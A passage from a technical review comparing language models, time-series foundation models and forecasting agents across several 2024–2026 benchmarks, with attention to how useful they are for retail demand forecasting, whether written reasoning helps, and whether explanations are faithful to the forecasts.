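For each data set, Yin and colleagues report the best result across models and noise levels, which they chose after seeing the scores. In their breakdown for one data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy improved by 63% at $\alpha = 0.005$ and worsened by 4% at 0.02, while GPT-4's worsened by 2% at 0.005 and improved by 29% at 0.02. A retailer would have to choose the noise level in advance, and a bad choice could eliminate the gain. Their theoretical argument implies that noise never makes a well-trained model less accurate, yet it made forecasts worse in 3 of the 45 combinations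 in that breakdown.

Xu and colleagues consider the conflict between the two findings unresolved and think that the noise interacts with the way each method encodes values. Differences between the experiments could also explain much of the conflict. Park and colleagues' clearest result came from noise-free curves, where the only pattern was exact repetition, which any noise destroyed. Yin and colleagues mostly started from real series that were already noisy, and they took the median over many altered prompts, which averages out effects that depend on one particular set of last digits. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Xu and colleagues suggest that future tests also ask the model to reproduce its input. If it cannot copy the figures correctly, it has a problem reading them that a better forecasting prompt won't fix.

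### Past values only, on 10,000 hard windows

The largest recent test is *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from a Salesforce team that also builds the Moirai foundation models. It contains 10,000 windows from 20 public data sets, each with past data and a future period to forecast. Almost half of the windows come from electricity and Seattle road-traffic data.

The team kept only windows that foundation models found hard. They ran several of the best foundation models on every candidate and measured each model's error relative to the range of the actual future values:

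$$\text{rMAE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\left|\hat{y}_t - y_t\right|}{\max_t y_t - \min_t y_t}$$

A window stayed in only if every foundation model's average error was at least 10% of the range of future sales. If future sales ran between 50 and 150 units, for example, every foundation model had to miss by at least 10 units on average. This rule biases the test against foundation models, since it removes the windows they forecast well and applies no similar filter to language models. Many of the remaining windows also contain surprises that no method could have predicted from the history, so the scores are a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary week.

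The language models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In the first condition, the team gave the models the past values and the number of steps to forecast, and asked for a plain list of numbers. Unlike LLMTime, this method uses no digit spacing or repeated samples, so it gives a single forecast without a range. To score every method by relative MASE, the team averaged its MASE within each of 78 groups of similar windows, divided each average by seasonal naive's average for the same group, and took the geometric mean of the 78 ratios.

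The table gives the results for both conditions. A step is one observation, anywhere from ten seconds to a day.

| Method | Information | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Past values | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TimesFM-3 | Past values | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | Past values | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
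| Chronos-2 | Past values | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| Toto-2 | Past values | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past values | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past values | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past values and facts about the future | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past values and facts about the future | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
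| MoiraiAgent | Past values and facts about the future | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

Given only past values, the four foundation models scored between 0.780 and 0.798. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.953, barely better than repeating the last season, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.109, worse than repeating the last season.

The gap is wider on longer horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 15% above that of the best foundation model at 30 to 60 steps, 35% above at 480 to 600 steps, and 27% above at 720 to 900 steps. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 31%, 67% and 47%.

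Part of the long-horizon gap comes from models returning lists of the wrong length rather than from poor forecasting. They often did this although the prompt asked for the exact number of values and repeated the request at the end. On the medium horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number 39% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2%. The team cut lists that were too long and padded those that were too short, which adds further errors. On the short horizons, at most 0.2% of lists had the wrong length.

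The short horizons are the closest match to a shop's 28-day order plan, and the comparison there is clean. Both language models beat seasonal naive, GPT-5.6 Sol by 15% and Claude Opus 4.8 by 3%. These margins are small, since a plain four-week average can beat seasonal naive by about 21%. For short horizons, every method was limited to a history at most ten times as long as the forecast. A 30-day forecast of daily data therefore used at most 300 days, so a forecast for December could not use data from the previous December.

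### Facts about the future

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models use written information. They wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand, each with a text that a forecaster needs in order to do well. In one task, the history is a short series of figures, and the forecaster learns from the text that they measure solar power, which must fall to zero at night. In another, the figures are withdrawals from a cash machine, and the forecaster learns that nobody will be able to reach the machine for a certain period.

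The score is a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the time steps the text affects and penalises forecasts that break a stated limit. Simply prompting a language model for the whole forecast did better than every other method tested, including foundation models, which could not use the text. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had the best average score, 0.159, and GPT-4o scored 0.274. GPT-4o's average rank across tasks was slightly better, so its worse average score probably comes from a few very large misses. Both models did well on tasks with facts about the future (0.075 and 0.121) and much worse on tasks with information about causes (0.398 and 0.858).

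These tasks show that language models can follow a relevant note, but not how often real notes are relevant. For tasks like the cash machine one, Williams and colleagues edited the actual data to match the text, setting withdrawals to zero for the stated period. A shop's notes are rarely so reliable, and a promotion listed as "large" in the calendar may have no effect.

The second condition of GIFT-Eval-CTX tests a similar question with newer models and far more data. Liu and colleagues supplied a short structured description of what would happen, rather than free text. One part gives the trend, the cycle, and the highest and lowest values over the whole forecast horizon. The other lists local events with their start, end, direction and size. The sizes are on a scale where the lowest past value is 0 and the highest is 100. If past daily sales ran from 20 to 120 units, a promotion that will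 lift sales to 170 has a size of 150.

These descriptions come from the actual outcome. Language-model agents with access to the history and the true future proposed the events, and code checked them and calculated their sizes from the real data. The checks required each local event to fall where the foundation models' average forecast was badly wrong. The prompt therefore contained a list of the foundation models' worst mistakes, with corrections, and an instruction to treat it as reliable. A planner may know that a promotion starts on the 12th but would not know that sales will peak at exactly 170.

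The gain is therefore what perfect information would allow. That information cut GPT-5.6 Sol's relative MASE by 41%, from 0.953 to 0.565, and Claude Opus 4.8's by 30%, from 1.109 to 0.781. The foundation models did not receive these facts, so the difference between 0.565 and the foundation models' 0.780 mostly reflects the value of the facts. A more informative result is that Claude Opus 4.8, given facts that partly revealed the answers, only matched TimesFM-3, which used the history alone.

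Some kinds of facts improved forecasts more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 0.780 with only the description of the whole horizon, 0.650 with only the local events, and 0.565 with both. In windows with a lasting change of level, such as a shop might have after a rival closes, the local events cut its error by two-thirds, from 0.890 to 0.294. The cut was 31% for temporary spikes and dips and only 6% for changes to a repeating pattern. On the longest horizons, the extra facts made its forecasts slightly worse, with an error of 1.119 with them and 1.070 without. Changing the shape of every weekly cycle means altering many values consistently, which is harder than moving a whole forecast up by 30 units.

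The models also did not always use the information they were given. The prompt stated the future range in ordinary units because an earlier version, which left the conversion to the model, sometimes led to huge errors. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the stated range in only 60% of windows and every stated event size in 41%, compared with 97% and 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

MoiraiAgent, Salesforce's own system, had the best score, 0.497. It has GPT-5.6 Sol get a forecast from Moirai-2 and then edit it with code. This solved the length problem, because the starting forecast always has the right number of values. MoiraiAgent beat GPT-5.6 Sol given the same facts by 5% on short horizons, 14% on medium ones and 23% on long ones. Some edits crudely replaced natural day-to-day variation with flat stretches or straight lines.

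### Known drivers in simulated systems

In practice a retailer usually knows a few future inputs, such as its own prices, and has to work out their effect from past sales. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tested this skill in *WhatIf-Bench*. They gave every model the past values of a target series and the past and future values of the drivers that affect it. Here the foundation models could use the drivers too, so the comparison is fairer than in the second condition of GIFT-Eval-CTX.

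The 100 target series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Ashok and colleagues then used fixed formulas to add the effects of the driver variables, so the correct answer for any future is known exactly. In some traffic tasks, for instance, an event multiplies one of these variables by a factor $f$, and the simulated average speed is divided by $f^{0.35}$. Speed falls by 22% when $f$ is 2, by 38% when it is 4 and by 52% when it is 8.

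Each history contains between one and 64 events in which one to five drivers change for a while and then return to normal. The model must forecast one more event. In a "replay" task, the drivers take values from a past event, as when a store repeats a 20% discount. In a "novel" task, they go beyond anything in the history, as when a store that has never discounted more than 30% offers 50% off.

Scores are skill scores. For $N$ tasks, with a model's error $m_i$ and the error $b_i$ of a forecast that repeats the last value,

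$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{m_i}{b_i}\right)$$

Over all 37,665 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a skill of 72.5%, meaning that its typical error was 27.5% of the baseline's, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70.0%, both at a high reasoning setting. The best foundation models, t0-gamma, TimesFM-3 and TS-ICL, scored between 61% and 65%, and an untuned XGBoost scored 43%. The foundation models' scores average the pinball loss over nine quantiles, but the language models' scores use only the median, because prompts for many quantiles produced badly formatted answers. Ashok and colleagues point out that this puts the language models at a disadvantage. On a plain percentage error of the median forecast, the best foundation model scored 58%, so the language models' lead was larger.

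| Model | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost, untuned | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model lost skill on the novel tasks, and the speed formula may explain why the simple models lost the most. Suppose the history contains factors of 2 and 4, and the next event has a factor of 8. The true fall in speed is 52%. A straight line through the two earlier points predicts a fall of 72%. A boosted tree can only predict levels from the history, so it predicts about 38%.

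Claude Opus 4.8's lead on novel tasks depended on how many drivers changed at once. When one driver changed, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 75%, far ahead of the other models. When five changed, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 19%, and t0-gamma led with 27%. Claude Opus 4.8 also did better when it had more past events, such as promotions, to learn from. It scored 24% on novel tasks with the fewest past events and 58% with the most.

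The XGBoost result shouldn't count against boosted trees in general, because Ashok and colleagues gave the model only the drivers at each time step, without past values of the target, and did not tune it. They describe it as the simplest possible version.

Claude Opus 4.8 was also much slower, taking 270 seconds per series compared with 0.043 seconds for t0-gamma. Forecasting M5's 30,490 item-store pairs one at a time would take about 95 days with the language model and 22 minutes with the foundation model. A retailer could send many requests at once, and a 28-day forecast is shorter than the 128 to 864 steps in this test, but the language model would still be far slower.

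### Why language models lead in one test and trail in the other

At the same medium reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.3% in WhatIf-Bench but did worse than seasonal naive in GIFT-Eval-CTX. The most important difference between the tests is the kind of problem. In the simulated systems, a fixed rule links the drivers to the target without random noise, and the prompt includes the drivers' future values. Finding that rule is a reasoning problem, which suits a language model. The prompt replaced names with labels such as "covariate 1", so the model must have worked from the numbers. The history-only windows contain noisy real data with no such rule, and the best forecast is a careful average of past patterns. Foundation models are trained for that kind of averaging, and noise made the prompted models less accurate in Park and colleagues' experiments.

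The baselines also differ. WhatIf-Bench compares each model with a forecast that repeats the last value, which is easy to beat on any series with a daily cycle, while GIFT-Eval-CTX uses a seasonal naive forecast, so a skill of 72.5% and a relative MASE of 1.109 can't be compared directly.

The format of the answer probably matters too. Ashok and colleagues gave the model a file with every future timestamp, asked for a value next to each one, and repeated any incomplete call, up to ten attempts. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to return a usable forecast on 16 of the 37,665 tasks. Liu and colleagues asked for a bare list of numbers and repaired whatever came back. A better prompt would therefore probably remove some of the language models' poor results on long horizons, but not the deficit at 30 to 60 steps, where the lists were almost always the right length.

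### What this says about shops

Neither test provides much direct evidence about shops. WhatIf-Bench has no sales data. Every driver in it affects the target, and each event shifts the target by at least 10% on average, whereas a retailer has dozens of possible drivers, many of which have no effect. The simulated events also never overlap, while a grocer may have a price cut, a display and a holiday in the same week. GIFT-Eval-CTX includes 97 windows from a sales data set and 130 from a restaurant data set. Together they make up 2.3% of its windows and 2 of the 78 groups in its average. Williams and colleagues' "retail" tasks use the cash-machine data.

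Other 2026 comparisons leave the same gap. *LEAF* (2026) tests sixteen language models against two foundation models, but on weather, commodity prices, share prices and news events. In the retail tests by Iyer and Dabbeeru, a tuned LightGBM scored a WRMSSE of 0.551 on the last 28 days of M5, the period the competition used for its final ranking. To be competitive, a prompted model would have to come near that score when given the same prices and promotions. A good score would still need checking on newer data, because the M5 outcomes may be in the model's training text.

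Until someone runs that test, the history-only result is probably the better guide to everyday orders. Daily sales of one item in one store are mostly noise around a weekly pattern, much closer to the real series in GIFT-Eval-CTX than to a noise-free simulation. The lead in WhatIf-Bench is more relevant to a smaller set of decisions, such as a first deep discount on an item with a long promotion history, where one driver changes and its effect is large compared with the noise.

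## Does reasoning in words add anything to a trained numerical model?

Prompted language models are less accurate than foundation models when both see only past values, but researchers have also built language models into forecasters and trained the combined models on time series. Two claims support this work, and they need separate evidence. The first is that weights learned from text make a trained forecaster more accurate, and the second is that writing out reasons before forecasting improves the forecast.

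### A language model inside a forecaster

GPT4TS and Time-LLM are the best-known designs of this kind. Both cut the sales history into short stretches called patches rather than writing it out as digits. For example, 96 days might become twelve patches of eight days. A small trained layer turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers like those the language model uses internally to represent words. The language model processes these vectors as if they were the words of a sentence, and a final trained layer turns its output into the forecast.

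GPT4TS uses GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It freezes most of the weights and trains only the parts that encode position and rescale values. Time-LLM uses Meta's LLaMA and freezes all of it. A trained attention layer first turns each patch of the series into a weighted mix of word vectors, which is then fed to LLaMA. LLaMA also receives summary statistics of the series.

### Taking the language model out

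Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested both designs and a third called CALF, which also uses GPT-2. They made three altered versions of each forecaster:

- The patch vectors go straight to the final layer, with no language model in between.
- A single attention layer with random starting weights replaces the language model.
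- A single transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times, replaces the language model.

The team trained the rest of each forecaster as before. They measured absolute and squared error on 13 data sets, giving 26 comparisons per forecaster. An altered version was the most accurate in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for GPT4TS.

These counts make GPT4TS look worse than it is, because three altered versions were compared with one original. If all four were equally good, an altered version would come first three times in four, or about 19 or 20 times in 26. So for GPT4TS, the language model made no detectable difference. The Time-LLM result has another weakness, because Tan and colleagues' rerun had a higher squared error than the original paper reported for all eight data sets that both covered. The originally published errors were lower than those of the best altered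 version on six of the eight.

The team also ran tests that don't depend on those reruns alone. For CALF, they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, which erased everything it had learned from text. After training on the time series, the version with random weights was the most accurate of four variants in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the version with the original weights was the most accurate in 3. When the team trained on only 10% of the data, where knowledge from elsewhere should help most, Time-LLM and its version without a language model were each the more accurate about equally often.

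The test closest to retail demand used daily withdrawals from British cash machines. Time-LLM had a mean absolute error of 0.432, which fell to 0.401 when a single transformer block replaced LLaMA. On weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the versions without LLaMA took about two. Much of the accuracy seems to come from splitting the series into patches, since a plain model with patches and one attention layer did about as well as the language-model forecasters on the smaller data sets.

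### The case for keeping it

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these tests were too small to show a benefit. Tan and colleagues trained each forecaster on one data set at a time, which leaves little use for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues collected 62 data sets with more than 8 billion observations and trained a single model on 55 of them. They tested it in 17 scenarios, ten on held-out parts of data sets used in training and seven on data sets left out of training.

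They kept all of GPT-2's layers and gave it a short text describing each series' background and statistics. In one design, they froze GPT-2 and converted the patches into mixes of word vectors, as in Time-LLM. In the other, they trained GPT-2 along with the rest of the model. They compared each design with a copy that had random weights and a copy without GPT-2.

The frozen GPT-2 with its learned weights was the most accurate of the three on six of the ten familiar data sets and six of the seven unfamiliar ones. For the trained GPT-2, the figures were seven and five. Compared with removing GPT-2, the frozen design reduced MAE by a median of under 2% on the familiar sets and 5% on the unfamiliar ones. The reduction reached 15% on solar power and 31% on Nasdaq share data, both unfamiliar. On road traffic and electricity use, both familiar, removing GPT-2 improved the forecasts by about 5%.

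GPT-2 helped most on series whose level or pattern shifts over time. A trained switch sent each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. In the frozen design, it sent 14% of the electricity patches through GPT-2 and 84% of those from an unfamiliar air-quality data set. Replacing GPT-2 with the newer and stronger Qwen-3 didn't consistently help, but leaving out the text made forecasts worse, especially on unfamiliar data.

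Results on the familiar data sets are more relevant to a retailer with years of its own sales records, and on those sets the two studies nearly agree. A chain entering a new country is closer to the unfamiliar case. Even there, Qiu and colleagues compared their model with old baselines, the 2024 foundation models Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, and Moirai was still more accurate on two of the seven unfamiliar sets.

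### What a decisive test would hold fixed

In a decisive test, the forecasters with and without a language model would have the same training series, number of trainable weights and information. Qiu and colleagues' version without GPT-2 presumably also lost the text about each series, since GPT-2 is the part that processes text. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the background facts in that text rather than from anything GPT-2 learned in pretraining. A fair comparison would give the version without GPT-2 those facts as ordinary input columns.

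The copy with frozen random weights is also an unfair comparison because it can only scramble the patches. It did worse than using no language model on all 17 data sets. The design that trains the random weights gives a better comparison because they can adapt.

The test should also include a current foundation model and tuned boosted trees, and it should use retail sales, which neither study's test sets contain. Beating other language-model forecasters is not enough. *T-LLM* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports beating them with a language model trained to imitate a small numerical forecaster, but the comparison that matters is with that small forecaster on its own.

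### Writing out reasons before the forecast

Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim in *TFRBench* by asking the same language models for forecasts with and without written reasoning. The benchmark, built mostly by Google researchers, has ten data sets, two of them sales data. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's MASE from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power and from 0.821 to 0.672 on monthly sales of car parts. On Amazon's share price and trading volume, reasoning raised the error from 0.715 to 1.114. The team calls this narrative bias, meaning that the model writes a plausible story about why the price will move, and the story makes the forecast worse.

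Reasoning also worsened the forecasts of a smaller model, Google's open Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Its MASE on car parts was 0.441 when it answered directly and 13.0 when it reasoned first. Its direct forecasts scored better than Gemini 3 Pro's with reasoning. This may reflect a weakness of MASE, which gives good scores to forecasts near zero for slow sellers.

The Gemini comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning itself. The team ran reasoning models at their default settings, so the models reasoned privately before answering even when they weren't asked for a written plan. The test therefore mostly measures what a written plan adds to private reasoning.

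A stronger claim from the same benchmark is not sound evidence about forecasting, because it depends on reasoning chosen with hindsight. Giving a language model TFRBench's reference reasoning raised the share of forecasts that beat seasonal naive from 40.2% to 56.6% on average, and from 54.7% to 78.5% on daily sales. To produce that reasoning, agents searched for events in the forecast period, wrote several candidate plans and scored each resulting forecast against the actual outcome. If none beat seasonal naive, they tried again with feedback, up to three times. The final filter rejected 84% of the candidates.

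The team cites the improvement over repeated attempts as a sign that the feedback works. On solar power, the success rate rose from 39.1% after one attempt to 70.4% after three. Repeated attempts could produce the same rise even if the feedback didn't help. If each attempt had an independent 39.1% chance of success, 77% of the series would succeed at least once in three attempts.

In a smaller experiment, TFRBench gave the models the real future events for 100 cases, and the average MASE barely moved, from 1.78 to 1.76. In GIFT-Eval-CTX, by contrast, facts about the future cut errors by 30% to 41%. The results probably differ because TFRBench's search agent lists only the name and date of each event, while GIFT-Eval-CTX also gave the direction and size of its effect. A model told only that a holiday falls on the 12th still has to guess how many extra units will sell.

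### Training a model to reason

Prompting may be a poor test of reasoning if the model has never practised on time series. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to reason about them and called the result Time-R1. They began with 3,000 worked examples, in which a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote reasoning that ended in the correct values. Then they used reinforcement learning. Time-R1 made many attempts at each forecast, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. The main part of the score depends on the mean squared error (MSE):

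$$r = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,\text{MSE}}}\right)$$

The reward is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Other parts of the score reward matching the trend, the seasonal pattern and the turning points.

Time-R1 had the lowest squared error, or tied for it, on seven of nine data sets, mostly by less than 3% over the best numerical network. None of the nine contains sales. To see how much the reasoning contributed, Zhou and colleagues changed or removed it on three of them:

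| Change to the reasoning | Electricity, hourly | Electricity, 15-minute | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer without reasoning | +3.2% | +4.3% | +6.9% |
| Reasoning swapped with another series | +10.9% | +11.5% | +17.5% |
| Conclusions about trend and season reversed | +14.1% | +15.1% | +22.3% |

Reasoning helped, but a model trained to skip it had only 3% to 7% higher squared error. Reinforcement learning mattered far more, since leaving it out more than doubled the squared error on all three datasets. Bad reasoning also hurt accuracy more than good reasoning improved it.

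### Does longer reasoning help?

There is little direct evidence on how the length of written reasoning affects forecasts. In TFRBench, the reasoning behind successful forecasts was about 400 to 600 tokens long for solar power, electricity and traffic, and 1,600 to 1,800 for share prices, where written reasoning made forecasts worse. The share data has five series per task, which probably explains much of the extra length.

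WhatIf-Bench comes closest to a controlled comparison. In its simulations, raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its skill from 70.3% to 72.5%. The gain is probably smaller for daily sales, which don't follow exact rules as the simulations do.

The evidence on models built to reason at length is mixed. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) reports strong forecasts from prompting such models without any training. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest squared error of any method on five of the nine data sets when given the same prompt as Time-R1 but no training.

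### Feeding reasoning into a foundation model

Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, leave the arithmetic to a foundation model and use a language model only to guide it. The system works in four steps:

1. For each training window, Gemini 3.1 Pro sees the history, the actual future and the events of the period, and writes reasoning that fits them.
2. A small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learns to write similar reasoning from the history alone.
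3. The system averages the small model's internal vectors and passes the result to a foundation model, such as Chronos-2, along with the numerical history.
4. Training adjusts both models together, so that the small model's text comes closer to the reference reasoning and the foundation model's quantile forecasts come closer to the outcomes.

With $L$ tokens in the prompt, $H_i$ the small model's vector for token $i$ and $W$ a trained matrix, the signal that reaches the foundation model is

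$$e = \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i\right) W$$

The small model reads the history as text, but the foundation model still works from the original numbers, so no language model has to write the forecast digit by digit. The future values are available only in training. For a real forecast, Gemini first drafts a plan from the history, and the small model works from that draft. A retailer with as many series as M5 would therefore need 30,490 Gemini drafts for each round of forecasts.

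On GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, STRIDE reduced Chronos-2's MASE from 0.698 to 0.674 and its CRPS from 0.485 to 0.454. The next table gives MASE on TFRBench. "Familiar" data sets resemble those used in training.

| Method | Daily sales | Car parts | Average, five familiar sets | Average, five unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.789 | 0.873 | 0.939 | 1.788 |
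| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.753 | 0.448 | 1.343 | 0.840 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.750 | 0.413 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.801 | 0.671 | 0.854 | 1.408 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.898 | 0.595 | 1.464 | 1.204 |
| STRIDE with Chronos-2 | 0.719 | 0.404 | 0.615 | 0.724 |

STRIDE has the lowest error in every column, but about nine-tenths of its gain over Chronos-2 on the familiar datasets comes from solar power and electricity, and about a twentieth comes from the two sales datasets. The two prompted models, which are older than those in GIFT-Eval-CTX, did worse than Chronos-2 on sales and worse than ARIMA on daily sales.

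Ahamed and colleagues used five GIFT-Eval data sets to test whether the content of the reasoning matters. In separate tests, they fine-tuned Chronos-2 on the same windows without a language model, replaced the reasoning with a generic description of the data set, and paired each series with reasoning about a different series. The table again gives MASE.

| Data set | Chronos-2 | Fine-tuned only | Generic description | Reasoning from another series | STRIDE |
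|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, weekly | 1.012 | 0.996 | 1.270 | 0.985 | 0.315 |
| IT monitoring | 0.647 | 0.523 | 0.506 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| Air quality | 1.047 | 1.045 | 1.093 | 0.832 | 0.721 |
| US births | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.525 | 0.834 | 0.627 |
| Daily sales | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.816 | 0.738 |

Reasoning about the correct series made a large difference on solar power and a moderate one on air quality. On IT monitoring, reasoning about the wrong series worked almost as well, so the content of the reasoning can't explain most of that gain. On US births, the generic description did better than the reasoning. On daily sales, the correct reasoning lowered the error by less than 1% compared with fine-tuning alone, while reasoning about another series raised it by 10%. A retailer would get most of the available accuracy from Chronos-2 without the language model.

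### Do the written reasons explain the number?

A planner might want the explanation even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. In STRIDE, however, the explanation cannot affect the forecast. The foundation model computes the forecast from the small model's internal state after the small model has processed the prompt, and the small model writes the explanation in parallel. The explanation and the forecast share the same inputs, so they will often agree, but the explanation doesn't show the steps that produced the forecast. If it reads "expect 140 units because of the holiday weekend", the planner will naturally assume that the holiday raised the forecast, though it may not have.

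TFRBench has another language model rate explanations from 1 to 5. On daily sales, STRIDE's explanations scored 4.95 for agreement between text and numbers, but 2.99 for describing the trend and season correctly and 2.06 for their treatment of events. An explanation written afterwards to fit the number could score just as well on agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reformatted the output before scoring, which may have improved the match. Both papers report that better-rated reasoning goes with lower forecast error, but the rating prompt that Ahamed and colleagues published with STRIDE includes the actual future values, so some of that relationship comes from the rating method itself.

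An explanation can also be true without being the reason for the forecast. In one published example, STRIDE forecasts hourly taxi trips in New York and attributes a dip at around 4 p.m. to drivers changing shifts. The small model was instructed not to name real-world causes, and the dip already appeared daily in the history. If drivers moved their shift change to 6 p.m., the forecast would probably still dip at 4 p.m.

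Experts can partly tell good reasoning from bad by reading it. In a study by Ahamed and colleagues, three experts rated 20 samples from TFRBench without seeing the forecast scores, and they rated the reasoning behind accepted forecasts higher on all four criteria. The gap was widest for forecasting correctness (3.88 against 2.72) and narrowest for agreement between text and numbers (4.07 against 3.78). But reasoning that experts rate highly may not be what produced the forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that coherent reasoning can be unfaithful, and that the mismatch is especially hard to spot in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made.

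A better test is to change the reasons and see whether the forecast changes. When Zhou and colleagues reversed Time-R1's conclusions, the forecasts got worse, so the text did influence them. But squared error rose by only 14% to 22%, and it should have risen far more if the forecasts had closely followed a reversed trend and a missing season, so most of the forecast evidently still came from the past figures.

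A planner can run the same kind of check by deleting a promotion that the explanation credits and asking for the forecast again. If the forecast stays at 140 units, the promotion did not affect it. The explanation is useful for catching wrong inputs, such as a promotion listed for the wrong week, but it is no reason to trust the forecast more than its past accuracy warrants.

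## Do agents that search, run code and call other models forecast better?

In the broadest test so far, from November 2026, the best agent's error was 16% lower than that of the best foundation model it could call. Four of its six main rivals did worse than that foundation model on its own. In a separate test with a newer foundation model, a coding agent improved accuracy by less than 2%.

### One run, step by step

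*CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which any language model can work as a forecasting agent. It has 49 general tools, plus extra ones for particular fields such as energy. Different tools fetch information, describe the series, relate outside information to it, and make or change a forecast. The information includes weather and other outside variables, dated events, written background knowledge, and past cases with their outcomes. By default, an agent has 30 rounds per forecast and can make up to four look-ups per round.

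In one published run, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast a week of requests to 311, New York City's line for non-emergency services, from 28 days of history:

1. **Profile the series.** The agent read the 28 daily totals to judge the recent level and pattern.
2. **Request forecasts.** It started from an ensemble, a blend of several forecasts, which did not fit its reading of recent demand.
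3. **Look up context.** It fetched the calendar and the weather, then checked both against the history. Demand was steady, with a regular difference between weekdays and weekends. Rain had little effect.
4. **Revise.** It rebuilt the weekly pattern and raised Monday's figure, but kept the weekly average close to recent demand. It made no correction for rain.
5. **Check.** The environment confirmed that the dates, values and number of days were valid. It could not say whether the forecast was accurate, because the outcome stayed hidden.
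6. **Submit.** The agent chose the revised version as its final answer.

The agent's revision cut MASE by 9.63% compared with the ensemble, which had forecast poorly. But a four-week average for each weekday would also produce a steady level with a weekly pattern, and it might have reduced the error just as much. Pan and colleagues do not report how that average would have scored.

### Agents against the models they call

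The full test covers 1,310 forecasting tasks from 25 data sets in eight fields, with data recorded at intervals from five minutes to a month. Two of the data sets are retail, and together they supply 85 of the tasks. One covers food sales at a single Walmart store in Texas, and the other covers hourly quantities sold.

The team tested its own agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 23 other methods, and the table shows a selection. MASE is the average over the 25 data sets, and the rank is each method's average position among the 24. ARIMAX is ARIMA with outside variables added.

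| Method | Type | MASE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CastWorld agent | Agent | 0.828 | 3.06 |
| MoiraiAgent | Agent | 0.896 | 8.23 |
| AlphaCast | Agent | 0.974 | 8.36 |
| Chronos | Foundation model | 0.991 | 7.85 |
| CastFlow | Agent | 1.083 | 10.12 |
| CastFSR | Agent | 1.098 | 12.56 |
| Moirai | Foundation model | 1.221 | 13.70 |
| TimesFM | Foundation model | 1.261 | 13.56 |
| Sundial | Foundation model | 1.273 | 12.97 |
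| TimeCopilot | Agent | 1.289 | 18.17 |
| TimeSeriesScientist | Agent | 1.422 | 19.13 |
| LLMTime | Prompted forecast | 1.668 | 22.00 |
| ARIMAX | Classical method | 1.713 | 15.45 |

The CastWorld agent also has by far the best average rank, so its lead is broad. MoiraiAgent, the tool-using system that came first in GIFT-Eval-CTX, had a lower average error than Chronos but a slightly worse average rank. Its lower average error therefore comes from large gains on some data sets.

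The other agents show that tools alone do not make a forecast accurate. TimeSeriesScientist prepares the data, plans, forecasts and writes a report, but its error was 44% higher than that of Chronos, which only forecasts. TimeCopilot automatically chooses and blends models, and its error was 30% higher than that of Chronos.

### What the comparison leaves out

The agent had information that some of the models it was compared with could not use. The original Chronos, for example, reads only past values. Of the environment's 1,220 context fields, 723 extend into the forecast period, and for the New York requests they include the weather that actually occurred. When Pan and colleagues removed context from their agent, its error rose on all three tasks they show, and on the retail task events mattered more than the other variables. Some of the gap between 0.828 and 0.991 therefore comes from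 the extra information.

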